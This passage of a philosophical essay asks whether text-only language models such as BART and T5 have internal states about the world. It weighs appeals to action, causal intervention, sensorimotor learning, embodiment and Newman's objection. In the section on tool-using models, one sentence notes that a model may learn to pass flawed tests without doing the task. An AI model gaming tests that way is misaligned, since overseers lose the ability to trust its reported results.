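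Williams uses training history to choose between these standards. A model that has had only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, because pre-training doesn't penalize a continuation that is probable but false. Human feedback can penalize an answer for being false, so a model trained with it can have the task of answering truthfully. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière up to this point, but adds that the task of the whole system doesn't settle what its internal states are about. A model that only predicts text might first work out the real capital, then change its answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

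He proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would adjust a model's internal geometry in two ways, once to fit the facts more closely and once to fit the statistics of word use, and compare the effects on performance. They would need cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. If fitting the facts helped more at some layer, this would be evidence that the model uses the match between its geometry and the world, even if performance were measured by how probable its words were.

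Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this experiment. They shifted two models' activity for a city away from the pattern that their probe associated with its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activity towards that pattern helped only a little. Williams points out that they scored the answers for truth, although neither model had been trained to give true answers, and that they didn't test the rival match between the models' activity and word statistics. He concludes that having only text as input and output doesn't in principle prevent a model from representing the world, but that further experiments have to show whether any model does, and which parts it represents.

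The beaker experiment has a similar gap. Replacing the vectors changed the model's output, but the vectors may have encoded only that the word "drain" had appeared, which would help to predict the text if people seldom mention a beaker again soon after that word. Texts in which someone drains one unit from a beaker that holds three would show whether the vectors encode the word or the beaker being empty, because the word "drain" appears but the beaker still has liquid in it.

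## The appeal to action

Someone who doubts that the second beaker is empty can pick it up and tip it over. BART and T5, the models in the beaker experiment, had no way to act on a beaker. Many critics think the ability to act matters more than whether information arrives as light or as words, because a perceiver's actions help determine what it senses next.

### A fixed text and a loop

During pre-training, a language model processes tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … from text that people have already written. A wrong prediction changes the model's weights but not the next token. For fixed weights, the model's state after *t* tokens is *s*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).

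A perceiver is part of a loop in which its actions affect what it senses next. Let *w*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, including the perceiver's body. Let *o*ₜ be what reaches the perceiver's senses and *a*ₜ what it does. Its policy π is the rule it uses to choose actions.

- *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ)
- *w*ₜ₊₁ depends on *w*ₜ and *a*ₜ
- *o*ₜ₊₁ depends on *w*ₜ₊₁

Acting doesn't exempt people from the input-function objection, because the state of a perceiver that acts is still a function of its past and present input. Its state depends on both observations and actions, so *s*ₜ = *f*(*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ). But the perceiver computed *a*₁ from *o*₁, and *a*₂ from *o*₁ and *o*₂, so we can replace every action with the observations that led to it, which gives *s*ₜ = *F*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ). (If the perceiver sometimes acts at random, its state also depends on the random choices, but these carry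 no information about beakers.) If action makes a difference to meaning, it must be because of the coupling, in which the agent's actions affect which inputs it gets.

A brain can be in the same state whether or not its commands affect its input. Suppose a brain in a vat works exactly like Anna's and receives a recording of everything that ever reached her nerves. It will send the same commands as hers did, at the same times. Whenever it commands its missing eyes to turn left, the recorded view shifts as if they had turned. The two brains differ only in what *would* have happened if they had sent a different command. Anna would have seen something else, whereas the recording would have continued unchanged. Someone who thinks that only Anna's states are about the world therefore has to agree with Putnam that a system's input and internal workings don't determine what its states are about.

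Requiring an agent to act on everything it thinks about would also be too strict. Ancient astronomers couldn't move Jupiter, but they had beliefs about it, some of them false. A more plausible requirement is that the agent has acted on *something*, which BART and T5 had not done.

### What an experiment adds

Suppose someone watches a switch and a lamp through a window. Half the time the switch is up and the lamp is lit, and the rest of the time the switch is down and the lamp is dark. The switch may control the lamp, or a hidden timer may operate both, with the switch not wired to anything. The table gives the probabilities under each hypothesis.

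| | Switch controls lamp | Timer controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Switch up and lamp lit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Switch down and lamp dark | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lamp lit, if you *see* that the switch is up | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp lit, if you *set* the switch to up | 1 | 1/2 |

The first three rows are the same for both hypotheses, so watching can't distinguish them, but intervening can. Statisticians write the quantity in the last row as *P*(lit | *do*(up)), to distinguish it from *P*(lit | up). Suppose you set the switch to up at times unrelated to the timer. If the lamp is ever dark, the switch doesn't control it. If the lamp is lit five times out of five, that outcome had only a 1/32 chance under the timer hypothesis. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 97 percent confident that the switch controls the lamp.

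The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a hierarchy of causal reasoning on this distinction. He argues that a system stays on the lowest level, association, as long as it only optimizes some property of observed data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote and dispute this argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. *To Dissect an Octopus* raises the same worry about Bender and Koller's octopus, O. O might never discover the causal structure behind the islanders' words, however long it listens, and its predictions could then go wrong when a rare event such as a bear attack becomes common. The essay allows that natural experiments might sometimes help. For example, a falling book that knocks the switch up would be as informative as a hand flipping it.

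Acting also lets a learner choose the most informative observations. Suppose a heater has 1,024 settings and we want to find the lowest one that boils water. Someone who picks the settings can halve the range each time and needs 10 trials, while someone who watches settings chosen at random needs about 1,500 on average. Choosing the trials puts more information into the input, so this is consistent with the bound that a state can't carry more information about the world than the input does.

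These are real advantages, but they concern what a system can *know*. Two people who disagree about whether the switch or the timer controls the lamp are still thinking about the same lamp. A person can think about something without knowing how it works, so a critic needs to show a closer connection between action and content.

### Learning from one's own movements

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, not the activation of an internal picture. On their account, vision differs from the other senses in how stimulation changes with movement, and they call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. As you walk forwards, the pattern on your retina expands, and when you blink, it goes blank. Blinking doesn't affect sounds, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one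 ear and the other.

This is a possible answer to von Foerster's point that all nerve fibres carry the same kind of pulse. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel when a sea monster scrambles the cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but by pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers should be able to work out which lights belong to which sensors and which levers move the vessel. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain is in a similar position.

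Their neatest example is a long straight line. The pattern of stimulation changes a great deal when your eye moves up and away from the line, but stays constant when your eye moves along it, because the same receptors stay active. It would stay constant even if someone had rewired the optic nerve at random, since scrambling a constant pattern gives another constant pattern. The brain could therefore detect straightness without information about how its nerves encode it. The same principle explains why steering the camera helps the person in Choe's dark room. If a bulb stays on while the camera moves sideways along a line, the bulb probably stands for horizontal lines.

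Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned the idea into an algorithm that infers the dimension of the space around it without knowing what its inputs and outputs are. In a follow-up, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, describe the sensory input as *S* = φ(*M*, *E*), where *M* is the motor output and *E* is the state of the environment. The algorithm has access to *S* and *M* but not to *E* or φ. It works as follows:

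1. While the environment keeps still, make many small movements and count the independent ways in which *S* changes. Call this number *b*.
2. Keep the motor output fixed while the environment changes, and count again. Call this number *e*.
3. Pool the two sets of changes and count the independent ways in the combined set. Call this number *c*.

The number of independent changes that the two sets share is then *b* + *e* − *c*.

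These shared changes are informative because either the body or the environment could have produced them. If you step to the left, your view changes as it would if everything else had moved the same distance to the right. But if one lamp moves and the others stay put, no movement of your head could have had the same effect. Only rigid movements, which shift or turn everything together, produce these shared changes. In a space of *n* dimensions there are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 independent rigid movements. That makes three in a plane and six in ordinary space, where you can move in three directions and turn about three axes.

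The team tested the algorithm on the simulated head of a rat. The head had 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, two ears and eight whiskers, and the simulation mixed their 90 signals at random into 300 numbers. The algorithm sent another 300 numbers to the head, and a second random mixture turned them into 16 controls for the position and orientation of the head, the direction of the eyes, and the pupils and eyelids. The environment consisted of nine lights.

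The algorithm found *b* = 14, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye both affect only how much light gets in. It found *e* = 27, which is three coordinates for each of the nine lights, and *c* = 35. So the number of shared changes was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, as it should be in three dimensions. The algorithm also found commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

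The conditions were favourable because the simulated head reacted instantly, its sensors could register every change in the lights, and the environment stayed still when the algorithm required it. Philipona and colleagues had not yet separated shifts from turns, and extracting objects from the signals was still a distant goal. Later work in the same programme, such as *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018), tries to make the estimate of the dimension more robust.

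Even so, the result bears on the syntax reading of the objection, which holds that internal states need an interpretation from outside. Nobody specified which numbers came from an eye or what a movement was, but the algorithm still recovered a fact about the geometry of its surroundings.

However, the algorithm computed the number 6 from a record of motor outputs and sensory inputs. A computer that had never moved anything would also get 6 from a copy of that record. The movements matter because of what they put into the record, and a system that didn't make them can still learn from it if it can tell which numbers were commands. (The recordings in Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiment about newborns would qualify, since they include every movement.) We also can't tell from the number which space it describes. The rat's surroundings were equations in a computer, and the algorithm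 would have found the same structure in a real room.

### Codes, readers and chairs

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks his colleagues' talk of neural codes hides the importance of the coupling between an organism and its environment. In *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019), he argues that scientists who say a neuron encodes a stimulus are describing a correlation from their own point of view, since they chose the stimulus and can compare it with the neuron's activity. The animal can't make that comparison. One example in the debate is the heart, whose cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, though hardly anyone would say they encode its speed. Brette adds that a code needs a reader. If we put the reader inside the brain, we have to explain how the reader's own activity means anything. He therefore wants to explain representation through the processes involved in coupling, rather than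 as a mapping from stimuli to neurons.

Brette's argument counts against treating decoding as evidence of content in brains as much as in language models, so it supports the careful objector who doesn't accept such evidence for any system. The argument distinguishes people from BART and T5 only because people are coupled to their surroundings.

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) argues that the coupling lets an agent test its hypotheses. A photograph contains only pixels, so an agent that classifies part of an image as a chair can't verify this from the image. If the agent has a body, it can try to sit on the chair, and may find that its hypothesis is false. The paper argues that a claim about what a sentence means can't be falsified in this way, because we can't run an experiment inside the speaker's brain and can only compare the sentence with other sentences.

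The first half of this argument is convincing. Sitting down only produces more input, such as pressure on the skin, but it also tests a prediction that can fail. The second half goes too far. You can test what someone means by "empty" by asking them to pass you the empty beaker and seeing which one they pick up. This test doesn't give certainty, but neither does trying to sit on a chair. A text-only model in pre-training can't run such a test because it can't ask anyone anything, not because its data consist of sentences.

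### Active inference and passive models

The most general theory behind the appeal to action is active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It builds on the predictive view of the brain that Hohwy defends. In this theory, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensory input. If you expect to feel a beaker in your hand and don't, you can either revise the expectation or pick up the beaker.

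In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) use the theory to criticize language models. They accept that brains and language models both rely on generative models, which can predict their own input. But an organism's model has to predict how its actions will affect what it senses, and the organism tests that model whenever it acts. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential to genuine understanding. *Active inference goes to school* draws a similar contrast, and connects an organism's actions with keeping its body within healthy limits.

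Constant testing can't be the whole difference, because pre-training tests a language model's prediction at every token, though the model doesn't choose the tests. In a later article, *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and Friston are more cautious about how much that choice matters. They allow that a large and varied enough dataset might contain every relevant regularity, in which case a learner might not need to act. But they worry that a system trained only on what people have written can't go beyond what people know, since it can't run its own experiments. That would limit what the system could discover, but it wouldn't make its states meaningless, since a person who never discovers anything new can still understand what others have found.

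Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, answered an early version of the case against passive models. They argue that passivity is a matter of degree and that a deployed model's outputs are already actions. People carry out plans that models write, other programs take model output as commands, and some of the text ends up on web pages used to train later models. In 2023, the effects of these actions mostly did not feed back to the model. Developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and little of what a model had done affected the next one's training.

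Kulveit and colleagues expected this loop to tighten. Developers might train new models on older models' published text, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously from its own outputs and people's responses. Kulveit and colleagues also noted that some fast but partial loops already existed, such as when a model searches the web during a conversation.

A model's own words also become part of its input. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a person being unable to tell their own actions from outside influences. This matters for the equations above because a model that only reads what it has just written isn't coupled to anything else, so its next input also has to depend on the world.

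### Other people's experiments

Even a model that never acts can learn from people who do. Suppose many people write about the switch and the lamp, some writing "the switch was up" and others "I pushed the switch up", and each then reports whether the lamp was lit. If a timer controls both, "lit" follows the first phrase every time but the second only half the time. If the switch controls the lamp, "lit" follows both phrases every time. The texts therefore differ depending on which hypothesis is true, and a model has to learn that difference to predict them well. Lampinen and colleagues make the general point that experimental results don't turn into mere observations when somebody else reads about them.

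This depends on people reporting their failures. If they write about the switch only when the lamp comes on, "lit" will always follow "I pushed the switch up", even if the switch does nothing. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes a similar problem with computer code. Programmers choose which cases their unit tests cover, and if those choices are systematically biased, a learner may be unable to separate the programmers' habits from the rules of the programming language. An agent that can run its own tests doesn't have to rely on other people's choices.

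Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a passive learner could learn how to experiment. Their first environment had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in each episode. Over five steps, an expert program set each variable in turn and observed the results. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In all of these records, D had no direct or indirect influence on E.

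The team then let the network act in new episodes in which D was the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, found the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating the action that had given the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

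They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, the model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could change an object's features and see whether picking up that object earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could find the right answer when it was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

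These results refute the claim that a system must learn by acting before it can act intelligently. The network still had to intervene during the test, because it couldn't find the new links just by watching. The causal structures were also small, there were few possible actions, and the records came from an expert that already knew how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to work better in general.

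The same weights can belong to a passive system one day and an active one the next. Suppose developers connect a text-trained model to the switch and it performs its first experiment. If content requires past action, the model's states aren't about the switch when it selects the experiment, but they might be a moment later. It seems more natural to say that the model uses what it already represented. A critic can respond, as historical theorists do about Swampman, that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Experiments on animals, such as kittens, that see but don't control their own movement provide more direct evidence about what action contributes to perception.

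### Models that act through tools

Since 2023, developers have gone much further in letting models act and respond to the effects of their actions. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 write programs, run them, read the error messages and try again. Developers also train models on the results of such attempts, for example by rewarding a program that passes its tests.

The equations for the perceiver describe these models well. The command a model writes is *a*ₜ, the state of the computer is *w*ₜ, and the text the computer sends back is *o*ₜ₊₁. If the model tries to delete a file and then lists the folder's contents, what it reads depends on both its command and whether the file was there. The model can also solve problems like the one with the switch and the lamp. Suppose a program crashes whenever a certain option is on, but people use the option only on old machines. The model can enable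 the option on a new machine and see whether the program still crashes.

Training on the results also avoids rewarding errors that human raters share. A program passes or fails a test regardless of what anyone believes, so training favours internal states that track what the program does. The tests can be flawed, and a model may learn to pass them without doing the task, but the senses also have weaknesses, which other animals exploit with camouflage.

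Replying that the computer's responses are still only text would not help, because the appeal to action was supposed to explain why the *format* of the input isn't what matters. By that standard, a text-only model that uses tools is active, while a network trained on stored video is passive even though its data are visual. The distinction between active and passive systems is therefore different from the distinction between sensory and text-only ones.

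So this version of the objection doesn't apply to tool-using models, at least for files and programs. Files are physical patterns on a disk that the model can create and destroy. The case of beakers is less clear. A model might control a laboratory robot, or ask a user to tip the second beaker and report what comes out. The second method relies on another person, but someone who directs a colleague by telephone also acts on a beaker through another person. Most models have never done either, so a strict critic could grant that their states are about files but deny that they are about beakers. A critic who requires only that a system has acted on something can't draw that distinction.

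BART and T5 fall on the wrong side of either line, because they learned from finished texts and the researchers never connected them to anything their words could change. Whether their states therefore lack content depends on whether action is necessary for content or only a very good way to gain knowledge. The strongest results about action, from the switch to the simulated rat, concern knowledge.

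Pezzulo and colleagues don't think that learning by interaction requires a physical body. They suggest that a digital sports coach could learn from athletes' results which advice works. But they hold that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies, and a failed test doesn't make a language model hungry or put it in danger. Because this complaint is about having needs, giving a model more tools would not answer it.

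## The appeal to the body and to felt experience

People who say that language models lack a body may mean any of three things. Concept empiricists hold that people build their concepts from sensory and motor representations, so a system that has never sensed anything has nothing to build them from. Others hold that signals have significance only for a living body, because it has to keep itself alive. Still others hold that experience acquaints us with qualities, such as the look of red, that no description of structure can convey. These claims are independent. A robot with a camera might have sensory representations but no needs, and a bacterium has needs but presumably no concepts.

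### Concepts built from sensation

In "Perceptual Symbol Systems" (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that thinking about something partly re-creates the brain activity that accompanied perceiving it. To think that the second beaker is empty, you would partly simulate seeing or holding an empty beaker. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a similar view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). Brain imaging gives this view some support. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller found in 2004 that reading "kick" activates motor areas close to those that move the foot. But that activity could be a by-product of understanding the word, much as reading about a lemon can make your mouth water.

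Chalmers distinguishes a weak thesis, that sensory representations partly make up some concepts, from a strong thesis, that they partly make up all of them. The weak thesis is plausible because of concepts like "red", but the strong thesis must also hold for concepts like "two". Descartes pointed out in 1641 that we can reason about a thousand-sided figure even though we can't picture it distinctly. Chalmers thinks the current evidence supports only the weak thesis, even for people. Evidence about people also does little to show that other kinds of thinker would need sensory representations, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

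Only the strong thesis, extended to every possible thinker, would imply that a text-only model has no concepts. Even then it wouldn't support the input-function objection, because sensory representations are functions of sensory input. It also doesn't explain content, a point Coelho Mollo and Millière made about Harnad's proposal. If the concept "football" connects to a visual representation of a pitch, something still has to make that representation about a pitch. Prinz looked for the explanation in the causes of our representations, which leads back to the appeal to causal contact. Concept empiricism therefore replaces the objection with a different one, about what concepts are made of, which wouldn't apply to a model with suitable sensory representations.

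### What matters to a living body

In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson uses the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sucrose is food only because there are organisms that can live on it. The bacteria can also go wrong, since they swim towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients but are useless to them. Having needs thus gives an organism a standard of success and failure, which a theory of content requires to explain error.

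Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the same tradition, adds that an organism must not only stay alive but also register whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth extends the idea to the brain in *Being You* (2021). He argues that the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the body's state, and suspects that consciousness depends on this.

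BART and T5 don't maintain themselves as living things do, or build or repair the computers that run them. This is a real difference between the models and people, but it doesn't depend on whether their states are functions of their input. An exact simulation of a bacterium could compute the same responses to the same signals without having a metabolism to maintain.

However, an individual's survival may not be the only source of a standard of success. Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, also lists natural selection and learning from feedback, and a language model can learn from feedback. Defenders of bodily significance have to explain why a standard that comes from staying alive can give a state content when one that comes from learning can't. They might say that feedback reflects what the trainers want, whereas an organism's needs are its own. But a child who learns to read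 a thermometer also learns from other people's corrections, and the child's reading can be wrong about the temperature even when nobody's health depends on it.

A body is not sufficient either. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model controls a robot. When someone asks for an apple, the model divides the request into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moves the robot. The model's weights stay the same even if the robot drops the apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues (2020) trained in a virtual room. The agent saw unfamiliar objects, received their names (one was a "dax"), and then got a reward for picking up the object named in an instruction. It had no physical body, but its success depended on connecting the word with the right object. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the connection between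 reward and objects gives the agent's states content, and a robot body without such a connection adds none.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) make a more general case in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics, but that the other three properties do need grounding. An agent can't prefer one state to another unless something outside its symbols makes one better, and it can't learn what its actions cause unless its surroundings respond consistently. But those surroundings can be digital. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It writes and sells software, keeps notes in files,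 compares the returns from different kinds of work, and asks a cooperative human to make bank transfers.

They also answer theories that tie intelligence to life by saying that survival is simply a difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment, and that a sufficiently demanding digital goal could take its place. These theories include the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's and that of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work Thompson and Di Paolo build on.

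This reply addresses how hard survival is but not what is at stake. An organism that fails to feed itself dies, whereas the imagined agent only misses a target that somebody else chose. One could raise the stakes by making the agent pay for its own computing and shutting it down when the money runs out. A strict critic would still object that anyone with a copy could restart it. Ma and Narayanan stress that the same computation can run on different machines, and conclude from this that a program isn't embodied. The critic can use the same fact to argue that a program has much less to lose than an animal.

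Their argument provides little evidence either way about whether the states of BART and T5 have content. It concerns intelligence, and a state might have content in a system that isn't intelligent, as an edge detector in the visual cortex arguably does. They also leave open whether text alone can provide grounding. The argument does establish that someone can require a connection to the world without requiring a body. A critic who requires a *living* body is objecting to the absence of life rather than to computing functions of input, and that objection would apply equally to a robot with excellent cameras.

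### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson introduced Mary in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982). She is a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room, where she learns every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black and white television. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts, though he later changed his mind. Other philosophers reply that Mary gains only an ability to recognize and imagine red, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. On all of these views, Mary gains something from seeing red that she didn't get from her studies.

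If language models have concepts, a text-only model's concept of red would be like Mary's inside the room. Chalmers thinks she partly grasps the concept, since she can use the word knowledgeably by relying on people who see colours, but lacks the full grasp that comes with experience. He also argues that if she were an ideal reasoner, seeing red might at most help her answer questions about it faster, because she could already work out the answers from what she had read. In that case, no written test could show whether a system had ever seen a colour.

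Mary already has beliefs about red while she is inside the room. If a misprint leads her to believe that ripe lemons are red, her belief is false. So a state can have content, and can be incorrect, without an experience of the quality it concerns. Her states are functions of her input before and after she leaves. Leaving changes which signals reach her eyes and what it is like for her to receive them. If a critic says that only the change in experience matters, the objection is about consciousness and no longer about input functions.

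The critic can answer that Mary isn't a fair comparison, because she has seen shapes and shades of grey all her life and can connect what she reads about red with things she already knows by experience. A text-only model has no such experience, only patterns of relations among words. It might then know only the world's structure, and there is an old argument that this would amount to almost no knowledge.

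### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we infer the external world from our percepts, the things we are directly aware of in perception, and that we can infer only its structure. For example, we can infer that the causes of the high and low notes we hear form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this kind of knowledge to what someone could tell a blind man about a picture. He found Russell's idea very attractive, but showed that it would leave us almost nothing to know about the external world.

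Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

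Suppose three beakers contain three units of liquid, one unit and none. The relation "holds more than" puts them in order, since the first holds more than the second and the third, and the second holds more than the third. Someone who knew only this structure, and not what the things or the relation were, would know that there are three things and some relation that puts them in order.

That is also true of the Moon, a spoon and a sneeze. Let *R* be the relation that holds between the members of these pairs, in this order, and nothing else:

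- (Moon, spoon)
- (Moon, sneeze)
- (spoon, sneeze)

*R* has the same structure as "holds more than" among the beakers. The statement would even be true of three beakers that held equal amounts, since we could list their pairs in the same way. The statement is false only if there are too few or too many things.

The same method works for every structure. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting the pairing of each thing with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. These fall into 104 different structures. Any three things have relations with all 104, so learning that *some* relation among them has a particular structure tells you nothing about them beyond their number. In general, if a diagram has *n* dots and a collection has *n* members, you can pair them off in any way and define *R* to hold wherever the diagram has a line.

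Newman considered the reply that *R* is only a list, not a real relation, and thought it didn't help much. Once the things have names, we can find relations that are more than lists but just as useless. If the names are *a*, *α* and *β*, then "has a name from a different alphabet" connects *a* with each of the other two. Russell would have to say that the structure belongs to an *important* relation. But if all we know about relations is which things they connect, we can't tell which are important.

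### Ways out for perceivers and for models

Russell accepted the criticism. In a letter reproduced in *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness 2012), he wrote that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". The printed wording may be unreliable, since *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing. Russell explained that he had always assumed some knowledge beyond structure. He thought we perceive co-punctuality, his term for several events sharing a region of space and time, and that this relation also connects our percepts with events nobody perceives.

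Naming the relation makes the knowledge substantial again, since "holds more than" isn't true of the Moon, a spoon and a sneeze, or of three equally full beakers. Newman had suggested much the same solution, but he saw a problem with it. If we can know one relation among unperceived things directly, it is unclear why we couldn't know other non-structural facts about them too, and Russell's division between structure and quality breaks down. In his reply to Russell's letter, Newman said that he seemed to grasp directly what it means for unperceived things to happen one after another. He doubted that he could say the same of spatial distance, which he thought he knew only from the qualities of his percepts.

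This argument was originally directed at human perceivers, so it can't by itself show that they have something text-only models lack. Eilan (2013), in *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*, extends it to every theory that treats perception as objects causing experiences. She argues that all such theories must give up at least one of three attractive claims: that objects outside the mind make our perceptual judgements true or false, that the concepts in those judgements refer to the objects' own intrinsic properties, and that experience gives us knowledge of those properties. Eilan keeps all three claims and rejects the causal theory, holding instead, as naive realists do, that experience is a relation to the object itself. That would let a person who perceives a beaker answer the argument in a way that neither a model nor a person who only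 reads about one could.

Text-only models need some other way to single out the right relation. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, reply that Newman's argument works only against the claim that *some* relation exists. They compared two specific relations, how close words are to each other in a language model's vectors and how close the same words are in brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. They fitted a map from the scans to the vectors using some of the words, then tested it on others. For the best models, the right word was among the map's ten closest guesses up to about a quarter of the time, compared with under 1 percent by chance.

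The test on new words makes this result more than trivial. With the Moon, the spoon and the sneeze, we wrote the list of pairs after choosing the objects, so it couldn't predict anything about a fourth object. But the result only connects a model with a brain, and doesn't connect either of them with a beaker. We can't learn what two maps are maps of by finding that they agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that matching structures can't explain why a state has one content rather than another, or separate a correct state from an error. It also warns that larger models may match better because they offer more opportunities for accidental matches, which matters here because Li and colleagues found closer matches in larger models.

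A better restriction is to count only relations that the system uses, a condition Williams calls exploitation. Li and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Accounts of brains need the restriction as much as accounts of models do. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) discusses theories that explain experiences by matching patterns of brain activity to the similarities among experiences, such as the similarity of orange to red. Many neural patterns will match trivially, so the paper proposes counting only those that later processing uses in a way that preserves the structure. Researchers can apply the same kind of test to a network's vectors.

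History offers a further restriction. As Mandelkern and Linzen argue, a word's history can connect it with a thing even if the speaker has no access to that history. Russell couldn't have used this answer, because he wanted to explain what we can *know* about the external world. A theory of content asks what a state is *about*, and that may depend on facts that the system doesn't know. So use and history can keep both perceivers and text-only models from having states that are merely about "some relation or other". They don't give a model acquaintance with any quality, and a critic may say that it remains in the position of the blind man who hears about a picture. (How much blind people in fact know about colour is a separate question, which experiments can address.)

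### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers asks how much thought is possible without senses. He begins with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they couldn't touch. Avicenna argued that the man would perceive nothing, yet would still be sure that he existed. This man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, a *pure thinker* that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. It might start with simple sums and eventually prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

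Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes what is conceivable to be possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that requires senses, just as water turned out to require hydrogen, though people could once conceive of it without any. He looks for such a reason in concept empiricism, which ties thought to the senses, and in theories that tie it to the environment, tools, the body or movement. These views would rule out pure thinkers only in their strong versions, on which all thought depends on such things. He finds the weak versions, on which *some* thought does, much more plausible, but admits that his case isn't conclusive.

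Arithmetic is an easy case because there may be nothing to it but structure. Similarly, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the meaning of "and" consists in its role in reasoning. A model that learned that role from text could have the word's full meaning. Beakers are a harder case because there is more to a beaker than its place in a structure.

Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker could still form hypotheses about the world outside it. It could suppose, for example, that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by certain laws. It would be mostly a *structuralist* thinker, without a full grasp of concepts such as "red", "loud" or "painful".

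The hypothesis about three quantities is more informative than the empty statement that three things stand in some relation, because it specifies that the relation is lawful. The Moon, a spoon and a sneeze are related by their order in our list, but no law connects them in that order. Chalmers counts causes and laws among structural concepts, whereas Newman's "structure" includes only what logic can express. Much therefore depends on whether a being without senses could understand causation. Newman suspected that we get our idea of causal proximity from percepts that occur close together. Chalmers sees no essential role for the senses in understanding causation. A pure thinker that can notice its own thoughts at least has examples of one thing happening after another, the relation Newman thought he grasped most directly.

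Adding language makes the being much less isolated. Chalmers calls the result a *pure thinker/talker*, which can understand and produce words but has no other senses. It could come to think about Barack Obama by reading sentences about him, because its use of his name would be causally connected to him through other speakers. Likewise, it could think that the second beaker is empty, though it wouldn't know what an empty beaker looks like. It is the closest of these imaginary beings to a language model, but Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are thinkers of this kind. He argues only that lacking senses doesn't prevent them from being thinkers of this kind.

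Chalmers's pure thinkers are conscious, though they experience little more than thinking. A critic could therefore accept everything he says about the senses and still hold that content requires *some* kind of experience. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, treats that as a separate question. He rejects the view that only carbon-based life can be conscious, because he thinks the connections between a system's parts matter, rather than the material they are made of. He also found no strong evidence that the language models of the time were conscious. Such a critic needs a reason to think that content depends on consciousness, as well as evidence that a given model isn't conscious. Showing that the model's states are functions of its input provides neither, because the brain activity of a conscious person looking at a beaker is also a function of its input.

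## What people and animals with limited senses or movement show

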